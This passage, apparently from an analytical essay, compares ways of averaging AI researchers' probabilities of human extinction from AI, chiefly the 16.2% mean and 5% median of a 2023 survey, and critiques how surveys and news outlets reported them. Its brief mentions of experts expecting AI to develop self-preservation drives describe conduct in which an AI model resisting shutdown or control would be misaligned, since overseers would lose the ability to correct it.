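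The difference between the 2023 mean of 16.2% and the median of 5% is large enough for such a test to detect. The test would need resolved questions on which experts disagreed as widely as they do about AI, over similarly long periods. Such data are scarce. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, had to use forecasts from 1988 and 1997 to study predictions up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on changes to national borders. Even these events, unlike human extinction, had precedents.

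Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves tournament forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise, the random errors that cancel out across people. When one researcher says 0.01% and another says 50%, part of the difference may be noise, but they probably also disagree about how AI will develop. If one of two such views is right and we have no idea which, the plain mean is the correct probability for us. *Average probabilities, not log odds* starts from a case like this, with one expert at 10% and another at 1%. The plain mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

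### The same averages applied to answers about AI

In the XPT, seven of the domain experts and superforecasters gave exactly 0% as the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. Without those seven, the answers still range from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. A published logarithmic chart of the superforecasters' answers plots the zeros at one in a quadrillion so that they are visible. The accompanying analysis leaves the zeros out of the standard deviation but keeps them in the interquartile range.

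A placeholder like that is fine for a chart, but it would distort an average. If one of the 88 superforecasters answered 0% and an analyst entered one in a quadrillion, the group's pooled odds would be 28% lower than if that person had given the median answer of 0.38%. Entering one in a million would lower them by 9%.

We can estimate both averages for the general question in ESPAI 2023 from the published statistics. Dropping the lowest and highest 5% of the 1,321 answers gives a trimmed mean between 12.4% and 14.1%, which is two to four points below the mean but still more than twice the median.

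The geometric mean of odds depends on the lowest 5% of respondents, the 66 or more people who answered 0%. If the other answers follow the bell curve on the log-odds scale that matched the published mean and spread, the results are roughly as follows:

- 6.3% if we drop the zeros
- 5.2% if we replace them with 0.1%
- 3.7% if we replace them with one in a million
- 2.7% if we replace them with one in a billion

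These figures assume exactly 66 zeros, and more zeros would widen the range. They also assume that nobody answered exactly 100%, since that answer would need its own replacement value.

If we replace the zeros with moderate values, the geometric mean of odds is close to the median of 5%, as we would expect from answers that are roughly symmetrical on the log-odds scale. If we replace them with very small values, it falls to about half the median. Our interpretation of the 66 answers of 0% can therefore more than halve the result. It has much less effect on the plain mean, which depends far more on the 66 highest answers.

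## Which statistic answers which question

AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment is 5%, and their mean estimate is 16.2%. The median shows what a typical researcher thinks, but not how likely the catastrophe is, going by what the researchers think. The mean shows that only for a reader who trusts all the respondents equally.

### The median as the result of a vote

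If the number of respondents is odd, the median is above a given number exactly when most answers are. The general question in ESPAI 2023 had 1,321 answers. If the middle one had been above 10%, the 660 ranked above it would have been too, for a majority of 661. If the number of respondents is even, the median can be above a number when only half the answers are. For example, if two people say 0% and two say 40%, the median is 20%, but only two of the four answers are above 10%.

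The median therefore settles every vote on whether the risk is above some level. The British statistician Galton (1907) argued in a letter to *Nature* that a ballot must arrive at the median estimate, because a majority of the voters reject every other estimate as too high or too low. He had in mind groups that must agree on one figure, such as a jury setting damages or a committee deciding on a grant. According to *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter in the biography *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, he objected that the average gives voting power to "cranks" in proportion to "their crankiness".

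Respondents also can't gain by exaggerating if the survey reports the median. When the median is 5%, someone who believes the risk is 30% can't move it closer to 30% by answering 99% instead. That answer would raise the mean a little, and a few hundred like it could raise the mean a lot.

The main objection to the median is that it ignores how high the estimates above it are. If 51 people out of 100 say 1% and the other 49 say 99%, the median is 1% and the mean is about 49%. The median correctly describes the majority opinion. But few people would board an aircraft if 49 of 100 engineers were almost sure it would crash, even if the other 51 considered it safe. Defenders of the median can reply that answers in real surveys aren't split this way, and the ESPAI answers aren't. Still, the example shows that the median is the wrong statistic for deciding how much precaution to take.

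### The number closest to the answers

Another argument for the median is that no other number has a smaller total distance to the answers. If we start below the median and move up by one point, we get a point closer to every answer above us and a point further from every answer below us. The total distance shrinks as long as more answers are above us than below us, and it stops shrinking at the median.

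The median has the smallest average distance to the answers, and the mean has the smallest average squared distance. For the ten invented answers, the average distance is 14.7 points from the median of 5% and 18.2 points from the mean of 16.3%. The average squared distance is about 717 from the median and 589 from the mean. The best guess at a randomly chosen respondent's answer is therefore the median if the penalty is the size of the error, and the mean if the penalty is its square.

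*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025), a survey of ways to combine opinions, applies this idea to groups whose members must all stand behind one figure. For example, executives facing a lawsuit over what their company believed could reasonably complain if the figure were further from their own views than necessary. If we measure distance by squares, the mean avoids this complaint, but another common measure leads to a geometric average. So the argument supports a particular statistic only once we have chosen a way to measure distance.

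It also concerns only the distance to the answers, which is a fact about the respondents. If we penalise the distance to what actually happens, the argument for the median disappears. Count a catastrophe as 1 and no catastrophe as 0. Someone who believes the probability is p and reports r then expects an absolute error of

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r

If forecasts are scored on absolute error, a person who believes the risk is below 50%, whether 16.2% or 49%, would do best to report 0%. Expected squared error is smallest when people report the probability they believe. This is why forecasters are scored on squared or logarithmic error, and why the "smallest distance" argument supports the median only as a summary of opinion.

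### The mean as the probability of someone who trusts everyone equally

Suppose you have no opinion of your own about AI risk, and you think that one of the n respondents has the right probability, but you have no idea which one. Your chance of having picked the right person is 1/n for each of them. Your own probability is then

P(catastrophe) = (1/n) × p₁ + (1/n) × p₂ + … + (1/n) × pₙ

which is the mean. *Average probabilities, not log odds* adds two conditions. The other respondents' answers must contain no further useful information, and you must still be unable to tell who is right after you have seen all the answers.

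The mean is also the natural figure for weighing losses, because expected loss is proportional to probability. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of L, a respondent who gives it probability p has an expected loss of p × L. The average of these expected losses is the mean probability times L, while the median times L is only the middle respondent's expected loss.

A measure that costs 10 units and would certainly prevent a catastrophic loss of 100 units is worth taking if the probability of the catastrophe is above 10%, because the expected loss without the measure is then more than 10 units. The 1,321 answers from 2023 have a mean of 16.2%, which gives an expected loss of 16.2 units and justifies the measure, but their median of 5% gives an expected loss of 5 units, which is too small to justify it.

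A vote among the respondents would agree with the median. Only 47% of them gave 10% or more, so a majority would reject the measure, including people who thought it only slightly too expensive. Many of those in favour expected a large gain. A person who answers 60%, for example, expects the measure to save 50 units after its cost. Unlike a vote, the mean takes the size of these gains and losses into account.

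In the 2024 round, the general question had a median of exactly 10%. With that median, a rule to act "above 10%" would reject the measure, and a rule to act "at 10% or more" would accept it. With the mean of 18.3%, both rules would accept it.

The mean of the answers is the right statistic for expected loss because expected loss is proportional to the probability, but not every quantity is. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 5% per year and another puts it at 0.1% per year, and we want to know how long humanity can expect to last. The experts' figures imply 20 years and 1,000 years, which average 510 years. The mean of the two probabilities is 2.55% per year, which implies 39 years. A reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggests calculating the quantity we care about from each expert's answer and averaging the results.

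The arithmetic also assumes that everyone agrees on how bad the outcomes are. Elkin and Pettigrew describe Jasper and Kamal, who are deciding whether to see a film that is either a nature documentary or a heist movie. Jasper thinks it is probably a documentary and likes documentaries, while Kamal thinks it is probably a heist movie and likes those, so both want to go. But if they average their probabilities to 50%, going looks worse than staying at home by either man's tastes. ESPAI respondents may also differ over how bad a permanent loss of human control would be, and the mean of their probabilities doesn't measure that difference.

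### Probabilities that add up

Three people consider three possible outcomes, of which exactly one must happen:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Person 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Person 3 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |

The means add up to 100% because each row does. The medians add up to 30%, which can't be right, because one of the outcomes must happen. Suppose a ticket costs $50 and pays $100 whichever outcome occurs. Each of the three respondents knows it is worth $100, but if they valued it as a group by their medians, they would put it at $30 and turn it down.

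The averages of log-odds from the previous section have a milder form of this problem. *Average probabilities, not log odds* has an example in which three experts each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging their log-odds gives 32.5% for each outcome, so the total is 97.5% instead of 100%.

Scaling the figures up until they add to 100% gives the right answer in the table above, but it can give a very wrong one in other cases. Suppose three experts each put the chance of a catastrophe at 30% and disagree only about the cause. One gives 28% to loss of control, another 28% to an engineered plague and the third 28% to war, and each gives 1% to each of the other two causes. The medians are 70% for no catastrophe and 1% for each cause, which add to 73%. After scaling, the chance of a catastrophe is 4.1%, although all three experts said 30%.

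Scaling would also make the probability for outcome A depend on whether anyone had asked about B and C, a drawback that *Average probabilities, not log odds* raises in a reply to a reader.

The statistician Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that weighted averaging is the only way to avoid such problems, under two conditions. Aczél and Wagner had obtained a similar result in 1980. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, state the conditions as follows:

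- The group's probability for an event depends only on what the members say about that event.
- If all members have the same opinions, the group has those opinions too.

If there are more than two possible outcomes and the group's probabilities have to sum to 1, only a weighted average meets both conditions. The weights also have to be the same for every event, so the group can't give a biologist more weight on plagues and less on war. The median meets both conditions, but the medians for the different outcomes may not sum to 1.

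For a single yes-or-no question, however, the median is coherent. If the median for extinction is 5% and the number of respondents is odd, the median for no extinction is 95%. The median is then also a weighted average of a kind, with all the weight on the middle respondent. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem by the economist Philippe Mongin that, when the members of a group share the same values, only weighted averages guarantee that the group never prefers an option all its members think is worse. The theorem counts against medians for the five-outcome question in ESPAI, but it gives no reason to choose between the median of 5% and the mean of 16.2% on the direct question.

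Critics have attacked McConway's first condition. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a man who calls two professors he doesn't know to find out whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. He asks both for the probability of each, and for the probability that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes the extraterrestrial theory seriously, the man should ignore that professor's answer about New Jersey. A rule based only on the answers about New Jersey can't use this information. ESPAI contains similar clues, since some respondents gave a lower probability that an event would happen by a later date than by an earlier one.

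Multiplying the mean probabilities for separate steps also doesn't generally give the mean probability of the final outcome. Suppose one person gives a 90% chance that someone will build very advanced AI and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do. Another gives 10% and 2%. Their probabilities of a catastrophe by this route are 45% and 0.2%, which average 22.6%. Multiplying the two means, 50% and 26%, gives only 13%. An estimate of p(doom) made by multiplying published means for separate steps can therefore be wrong by a large factor.

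Elkin and Pettigrew show that averaging can expose people to a certain loss even when they all agree that two events are unrelated. In their example, Bill and Sue disagree about the chance that a biased coin lands heads and about the chance of rain, but both consider the two independent. Their mean answers are 42.5% for heads and 55% for rain, which multiply to 23.4%, but their mean answer for heads and rain together is 20.75%. If they bet at these averaged odds and still treat the coin and the weather as unrelated, a bookmaker can make them lose money for certain. Dietrich and List reply that geometric and multiplicative averages have the same fault, so it is no reason to prefer them.

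### A guarantee against the best respondent

The mean can never be much worse than the best respondent by a logarithmic score, even if nobody knows in advance who that is. Let q be the probability that the best respondent gave to what actually happened. The mean of n answers is at least q/n, because the other answers can't be negative. Taking negative logarithms gives

loss of the mean ≤ −log(q/n) = −log q + log n

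The mean's loss therefore exceeds the best respondent's by at most log n, or about 7.2 for 1,321 respondents using natural logarithms. This is a weak guarantee for one question, since it allows the mean to be as low as 1/1,321 of the best answer.

The guarantee is stronger if more respondents were right. If a share s of them gave at least probability q to what happened, the mean's loss exceeds −log q by at most log(1/s), which is 1.4 when s is a quarter. The guarantee also becomes valuable over a long series of questions. If we start with equal weights and increase the weight of respondents who do well, the total extra loss compared with the best respondent is still at most log n, however many questions there are. Human extinction is a single question, so this benefit doesn't apply to it.

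The median has no such guarantee. If 51% of respondents say 0% and the other 49% say 99%, the median is 0%, and its loss is infinite if the catastrophe happens. A single answer of 0% has the same effect on the geometric mean of odds.

For squared error, as noted earlier, the mean is never worse than the average respondent. The Diversity Prediction Theorem, which Elkin and Pettigrew discuss, gives the exact difference. It is the variance of the answers, which is the square of the standard deviation. For the general question in 2023, the variance was 0.23², or about 0.053. The mean will therefore beat the average respondent by 0.053, whatever happens:

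| Squared error (lower is better) | If no catastrophe happens | If a catastrophe happens |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the respondents | 0.079 | 0.755 |
| Mean, 16.2% | 0.026 | 0.702 |
| Median, 5% | 0.003 | 0.903 |

The median scores better than the mean if humanity survives, and worse than the average respondent if it doesn't. By the logarithmic score, a reader who thinks p(doom) is above 9.6% should expect the mean to do better than the median, and a reader who thinks it is lower should expect the reverse. The scores therefore can't settle the choice between the two for a reader who has no opinion yet.

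One popular argument for the mean, that it can be more accurate than every individual guess, doesn't apply to p(doom). *Surowiecki's Levy and Peart's Mistake* makes this point about the mean in a blog post on a contest that Galton studied. The median can't be more accurate than every guess when the number of guesses is odd, because it is then one person's own guess. In Galton's contest the mean was closer to the truth than the median, but the true answer lay among the guesses. The outcome of a yes-or-no question is always at one end of the scale, so the respondent closest to that end is at least as accurate as the mean.

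### Whether every respondent deserves equal trust

The strongest arguments for the mean assume that all respondents deserve equal trust. Philosophers have discussed this assumption mostly for two people. Under Adam Elga's "equal weight view", as Elkin and Pettigrew describe it, if you consider a friend as likely as yourself to judge a claim correctly and the two of you then disagree, you should think you are each equally likely to be right. The rule is based on your opinion of the friend before you hear their answer.

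But an answer can also change your opinion of the person who gives it. In an example by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a colleague denies that two plus two is four. We would conclude that something is wrong with the colleague and remain just as sure of the sum. An answer of 100% on the extinction question may come from someone with an unusually good argument or from someone who misread the question, and it counts fully toward the mean either way.

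A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a counterexample to using the mean. Nine people say that the chance of winning the lottery with random numbers is one in 100 million, and a tenth person says one in ten. The mean is about 1%, which would make a cheap ticket look like an excellent investment. The author replies with a case in which the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine calculate from the sequence's length that it is about one in 100 million. The tenth has looked up the sequence, found that all known variants of the Covid virus contain it, and says one in ten.

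The answers are identical for the lottery and the virus, so no formula that uses only the answers can be right for both. The median is right only for the lottery. To decide whether it is right for p(doom), we would need to know why some people gave high answers.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he contacted, to find out how well they knew the arguments. Many didn't know basic AI safety concepts. For instance, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with these concepts.

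This is at most a weak reason to give worried experts more weight. People who worry about AI are more likely to read about the danger, so the worry may have come before the knowledge. The safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, and most came from the fellowship programme where Field worked. They were also somewhat less familiar with harder machine learning concepts. If we weighted respondents by knowledge, the result would depend on which kind of knowledge we tested.

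O'Donovan and colleagues take a different view of expertise, citing work in the sociology of technology which predicts that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step removed. They also advise scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake. Both points count against treating the most confident answers, high or low, as the best informed. But the survey answers don't show how close respondents are to the technology or what stakes they have.

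We can test how much the decision above depends on trusting all respondents equally. The quarter of respondents with the highest answers contributed between 10.0 and 13.6 of the 16.2 points in the mean. If we gave each of them half the weight of everyone else, the weighted mean would be between 10.7% and 12.8%, still above the 10% threshold for acting. If we gave them a third of the weight, it would be between 8.6% and 11.4%, and we couldn't tell from the published figures whether to act.

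There is also a logical problem with the simplest form of equal trust. Suppose you would adopt either of two experts' probabilities if you heard only that one, and the average if you heard both. Elkin and Pettigrew report that this is impossible unless you are certain that the experts agree. Call their answers A and B. After you hear A, your probability is A, and it should also equal what you expect your probability to be once you have heard B as well:

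A = (A + E[B given A]) / 2, so E[B given A] = A

The same argument with the experts swapped gives E[A given B] = B. It follows that E[AB] equals both E[A²] and E[B²], and therefore

E[(A − B)²] = E[A²] − 2E[AB] + E[B²] = 0

The average squared difference is zero, so you must expect no disagreement. Someone who wants to use the mean therefore can't fully trust any single respondent. If they had heard only one answer, they would have to allow for what the others might have said.

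### Shared and independent evidence

The mean always lies between the lowest and highest answers, but as explained in the case for extremizing, people with independent evidence can together justify a probability outside that range. If the climate experts on a panel each start with a much lower estimate and raise it to 90% because of different private evidence, Dietrich and List argue that the group's estimate should be above 90%.

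For independent evidence, the combined odds are the starting odds multiplied by the change that each person's evidence justifies:

combined odds = O₀ × (o₁/O₀) × (o₂/O₀) × … × (oₙ/O₀)

Here O₀ is the odds everyone started from and o₁ to oₙ are their final odds. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with two experts who both say 25%. If they started from 50%, each found evidence against the event, and the combined probability is 10%. If they started from 10%, each found evidence for it, and the combined probability is 50%.

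With more people, the formula soon gives absurd results for p(doom). If ten people all started from 1% and now say 5%, the combined probability would be above 99.99%. If they had started from 10%, it would be about 0.006%. No one would draw either conclusion from the answers of ten AI researchers, because they don't have ten separate bodies of evidence. They have mostly read the same papers and used the same AI systems, and they disagree about what these imply.

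*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) works out examples between the two extremes. When information that only one of two experts had becomes known to both, the combined forecast should move less far beyond their average. In one example, it should also be less extreme than the average in more cases.

Dietrich and List favour geometric averaging when all the evidence is shared, because of how it handles new evidence, but applying it to survey answers raises the problem with zeros described in the previous section. They defend the ordinary average as a fair way to represent a group, but they don't think it makes the best use of the group's evidence. If they are right, the average of 16.2% is easier to justify as a fair summary of AI researchers' opinions than as a forecast. Someone who thinks that one respondent is right, but can't tell which, would still forecast 16.2%.

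### What disagreement adds, and what happens with two camps

A large gap between the mean and the median proves that respondents disagree, because the gap can't exceed the standard deviation. But respondents can also disagree when the gap is small. If half of a group says 1% and the other half says 99%, the mean and median are both 50%, just as they would be if everyone had said 50%.

The difference matters for decisions even to someone who trusts the mean completely. The measure in the earlier example costs 10 units and prevents a loss of 100. If we could first find out which of the 2023 respondents has the right probability, we would pay for the measure only when that probability was at least 10%. There is a 47% chance of this, so the measure would cost 4.7 units on average. Otherwise we would accept the risk, which adds between 0.4 and 1.8 units of expected loss. The total is between 5.1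 and 6.5 units, compared with 10 for taking the measure straight away.

Finding out who is right would therefore be worth between 3.5 and 4.9 units, up to about half the cost of the measure. If all 1,321 people had said 16.2%, the mean would be the same and finding out would be worth nothing. Research that could settle the dispute is valuable because the answers are so far apart, which the mean alone doesn't show.

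If opinion splits into two camps, both statistics can be misleading. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say 1% and 40 say 90%. The median is 1%, which describes one camp and leaves out the other. The mean is 36.6%, which nobody believes. If eleven people moved from the larger camp to the smaller one, the median would jump to 90% and the mean would rise to 46.4%.

Field found two sets of beliefs among his experts. Those who saw AI as a tool that humans can switch off tended to think that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to want precautions. But his evidence is that these beliefs tend to go together, which would also be true if most experts were somewhere in the middle. The ESPAI answers, as shown earlier, fit a continuous spread better than two separate groups.

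Someone who trusts each respondent equally can still use the mean of 36.6%, since it expresses their own uncertainty about which camp is right. However, if everyone in a camp relies on the same argument, it is less clear that the larger camp deserves more weight. Someone who trusted the two arguments equally would put the risk at 45.5%, regardless of how many people held each view. The size of each camp would matter only if better arguments tended to persuade more people.

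## Which number survey authors and journalists report

Grace and colleagues published a table with the mean, median, standard deviation and interquartile range for every version of the 2023 extinction question. Most people who have heard of the survey never see that table. They read an abstract, announcement or news story whose writer had room for only one or two numbers and had to choose which to report.

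### What the survey authors put first

In the abstract of the 2023 paper, Grace and colleagues reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The abstract omits both the mean and the median probability of extinction. The range covers the results of four questions and is not a margin of error. The lowest share comes from the question that asks people to divide 100% among five outcomes, and the highest from the one about loss of control.

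AI Impacts put the median first in its announcement. Its post on X of 4 January 2024, quoted by DailyAI, has "Median 5% or more" for extinction or something similar, followed by "about a third to a half give over 10%". The summary on its blog has the same two statistics in the same order, but with "10% or more" instead of "over 10%". As explained earlier, counting only answers over 10% can nearly halve the group. Neither the post nor the abstract includes the mean of 16.2%.

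In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Katja Grace calls the median of 5% the survey's "headline result". She defends it against the charge that worried researchers produced it, but she doesn't explain why the headline is the median and not the mean. The median does suit her argument, because all four questions had a median of 5% or 10%, so she can say that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% or more however AI Impacts asks. The means varied more (9%, 14.4%, 16.2% and 19.4%) and would have been harder to summarize in a headline.

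One step in Grace's argument would support a higher figure. People asked only about the next 100 years had a median of 5%, and a catastrophe at any time can't be less likely than one within a century, so she infers that the median for all time is at least 5%. She reasons the same way from the version about loss of control, which is only one possible cause. That version had a median of 10%, which implies that the median for all causes should be at least 10%, but people asked directly about all causes had a median of 5%. "At least 5%" is the strongest statement that fits every version.

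Grace came closest to giving a reason in a January 2024 interview, excerpted on OODA Loop. She said that a general belief in a risk that isn't tiny is "much more telling than the exact percentage risk". On that view, the mean is of little use because it depends heavily on the size of the highest answers. The median, or the share of respondents who see such a risk, is enough to show that the belief is common.

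The same paper's best-known risk figure is a median, but its best-known date, the year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, comes from a mean. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's pairs to estimate that person's probability for any year, then averaged the curves. The averaged curve, which gives the mean of the respondents' probabilities for each year, reaches 50% in 2047. Averaging the respondents' probabilities of extinction in the same way gives 16.2%.

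AI Impacts did not average the years themselves, which would have let a few very late answers pull the mean later. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom describe this problem in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013, they asked experts for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. The median was 2040 and the mean was 2081. They explained that the mean was later because some people name dates centuries away, while nobody can name a date equally far in the other direction, since it would be in the past. Probabilities of extinction are skewed in the same way when the median is near zero. But when Müller and Bostrom asked how good or bad the result would be for humanity, they reported means, with 13% for "on balance bad" and 18% for existential catastrophe. Because means can be added, they could combine these into a chance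 of about one in three that things turn out badly.

The Forecasting Research Institute mostly reports medians. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, gives the median year by which respondents see even odds that AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The medians are 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. When the answers are years, the median is the safer choice, for the reason Müller and Bostrom gave.

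The organisers of the February 2026 survey of safety leaders reported both the median and the mean. For human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. For the year in which human-level AI has a 50% chance of existing, the median was 2033 and the mean 2034. Reporting both shows that the choice of statistic matters for the probability but hardly at all for the date.

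The title of AI Impacts' September 2026 paper describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" and includes no probabilities. The announcement on the organization's home page has no risk figure either. The two press accounts of that survey round discussed below each give a mean of about 18% and a median of 10%, so reporters had access to both figures.

### The 5% in the press

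The 2023 results came out on 4 January 2024. Several news outlets covered them within a day, and Scientific American later wrote that the headlines were all variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

IT Brew called the 5% median an "average estimate". This is defensible because statistics textbooks count the median as a kind of average, but most readers take an average to be the mean, which was 16.2%.

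Felton (2024) mistakenly reported two medians as means in the IFLScience article *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. He wrote that "the mean prediction put the odds at 5 percent" and that the question about the next 100 years produced the same mean. The actual means were 16.2% and 14.4%.

A mean of 5% would be implausible, because 47% of respondents to the general question gave 10% or more. Even if all of them had answered exactly 10%, they would have contributed 4.7 points to the mean, leaving 0.3 points for the other 53%. The average answer in that second group would have to be about 0.6%. Felton quoted shares of this kind in his next paragraph, so his readers had most of the information they needed to notice the conflict.

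Other outlets used the question about five outcomes, on which 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" results such as human extinction. OODA Loop wrote that almost 58% of researchers said "that there is a 5 per cent chance". FOX 9 used nearly the same sentence in *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) and credited the findings to *New Scientist*, although they come from AI Impacts' paper. Business Insider wrote in *There's only a 5% chance of AI making humans extinct* (2024) that almost 58% of the 2,778 researchers thought the threat was "about 5%".

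All three sentences leave out the words "or more", which changes their meaning a great deal. Only about a fifth of respondents gave an answer from 5% to just under 10%, about a third as many as Business Insider reported. Its description also hides the high answers, because a reader would assume that everyone in the majority answered roughly 5%.

The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) reported that a majority of respondents put the risk at 5% or greater, and that this figure applies if AI becomes more intelligent than humans. That condition, which the other outlets left out, is close to the assumption in the five-outcome question. In a profile of Grace that September, Time (2024) also reported that a majority gave at least 5%.

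Felton and IT Brew quoted the direct extinction question and the others quoted the five-outcome question, but all of them reported 5% because the two questions have the same median. This made it easy to overlook that there were two questions. Their means are very different, at 16.2% and 9% respectively. If the outlets had reported means, readers would have seen two conflicting figures for what looked like one survey result, and someone would probably have asked why.

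Journalists can also understate the share of worried respondents. A Gizmodo caption under a chart from the survey refers to "some researchers" who gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction through loss of control, but 51% of respondents did so on that version of the question. DailyAI copied the range from the abstract and reproduced AI Impacts' post with the median, so its readers got both the typical answer and the share of people who were more worried.

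Scientific American reported the median correctly, as half of the respondents giving 5% or more. The critics in the article objected to the survey's questions, choice of venues and funding, but not to the 5%. The article doesn't mention the mean, so readers persuaded that the survey exaggerates the danger would not have learned that its authors had a figure three times as high and left it out of their headline.

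### How "half of AI researchers" and "a 23% chance" travelled

Long before the 2023 results appeared, people were repeating the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of extinction from AI. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin objects that it had spread so widely that people took it for an established fact, although only 4% of those invited to the survey had answered the question behind it.

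The claim may come from either of two questions in the 2022 round. One is the version of the extinction question about human inability to control AI. It had 162 answers and a median of 10%, so at least 81 people gave 10% or more. The other is the five-outcome question, where 48% of the 559 respondents gave at least 10% to "extremely bad" outcomes, and 48% is easily rounded to "half". Some people have combined the 48% from the second question with the wording about loss of control from the first.

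Sundin's 4% is arithmetically correct. AI Impacts usually gets replies from about 17% of the people it invites, so the 738 respondents in 2022 imply roughly 4,300 invitations, and 162 is just under 4% of that. But it isn't a response rate in the usual sense, because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random and most people never saw the one about loss of control. Grace explains in the *FAQ* that people who see a question nearly always answer it. In 2023, an average of 96% did.

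The 162 people were randomly assigned, so they differ from the other respondents only by chance. The main weakness is the 17% response rate, which affects every result of the survey equally. With only 162 answers, the share who gave 10% or more has a margin of error of about eight points, so the true figure among people willing to respond could be 45% or 58%.

A better objection is that the claim depends on its wording. The general question had 149 answers in 2022 and a median of 5%. At least 75 people therefore answered 5% or less, so fewer than half answered 10% or more. Someone who wanted a smaller number could have used the same survey to say, just as truthfully, that most AI researchers put the risk below 10%. The phrase "exterminate humanity", in the claim as Sundin reports it, also goes further than the question, which includes permanent disempowerment.

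Larger samples have since made the claim more accurate than it was when it spread. In December 2024, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, across all three versions of the question. Portfolio uses this result in its one-sentence teaser, which states that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or loss of power at 10% or more. Because the teaser mentions both events, it is close to what AI Impacts asked.

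In its first summary of the LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that "the average expert" saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The rapid scenario includes AI that writes prize-worthy novels and finds new cures for cancer. In November 2025, critics pointed out that the institute had not asked the experts for that probability, but for the percentage of the panel that would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for the state of the world. The institute had to correct the figure.

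The difference can be large. Take an expert who thinks the rapid scenario has a 10% chance, a moderate one 50% and a slow one 40%. The panellists won't all agree in 2030 about which scenario fits best. Suppose that 80% of them would choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, 20% if it is moderate and 5% if it is slow. The expert should then predict an average vote for "rapid" of

0.10 × 80% + 0.50 × 20% + 0.40 × 5% = 8% + 10% + 2% = 20%

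This is twice the expert's own probability for the rapid scenario. Under other assumptions, the vote share could be lower than the probability, so nobody can convert the 23% into a probability without knowing how each expert expects the panel to vote. A scenario can also be the best match without every detail coming true. If progress is fast but AI hasn't cured anything, panellists may still choose "rapid" because the other descriptions fit even less well.

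The critics were right, and the institute rewrote the sentence. In the new version, the average expert thinks that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. But the old version had already spread, and in December 2025 the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still told readers that the average expert sees "only a 23% chance".

"The average expert" is also an awkward phrase. Elsewhere in the same summary, the institute writes "the median expert", for example when it forecasts that generative AI will assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. Readers are unlikely to notice the change. The institute probably used the mean here because the vote shares for the three scenarios have to add up to 100%, and medians may not. But the mean may not match any one expert's forecast, so a clearer wording would have been "On average, experts predict that 23% of the panel will choose the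 rapid scenario".

Published polls may also affect answers that seem independent of them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* correctly repeats the 2023 median of 5% and mean of 16.2%, but warns that the models' answers probably echo expert polls in their training data. In 18% of cases, the model's explanation of its estimate mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. A journalist who quotes an AI system's 10% as support for the researchers' 10% may be counting the same evidence twice.

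### One person's 10% and a survey's 10%

In September 2026, the most often cited estimate of extinction risk came from individuals rather than surveys. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on making AI systems follow human values, wrote on X that he thinks the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade is more than 10%.

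The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) is based on Hubinger's estimate. The article correctly attributes the figure to him, but the summary at the top attributes it to a group, "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", and changes "within the next decade" to "this decade". The shorter deadline appears to come from Coxon, who wrote that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade" but gives no probability in the article. The Los Angeles Times cited no survey, so readers could not tell how Hubinger's estimate compares with other researchers' estimates.

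International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC the same week that a 10% chance within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. He seems to have been judging a number already in circulation. If so, his 10% and Hubinger's aren't independent estimates.

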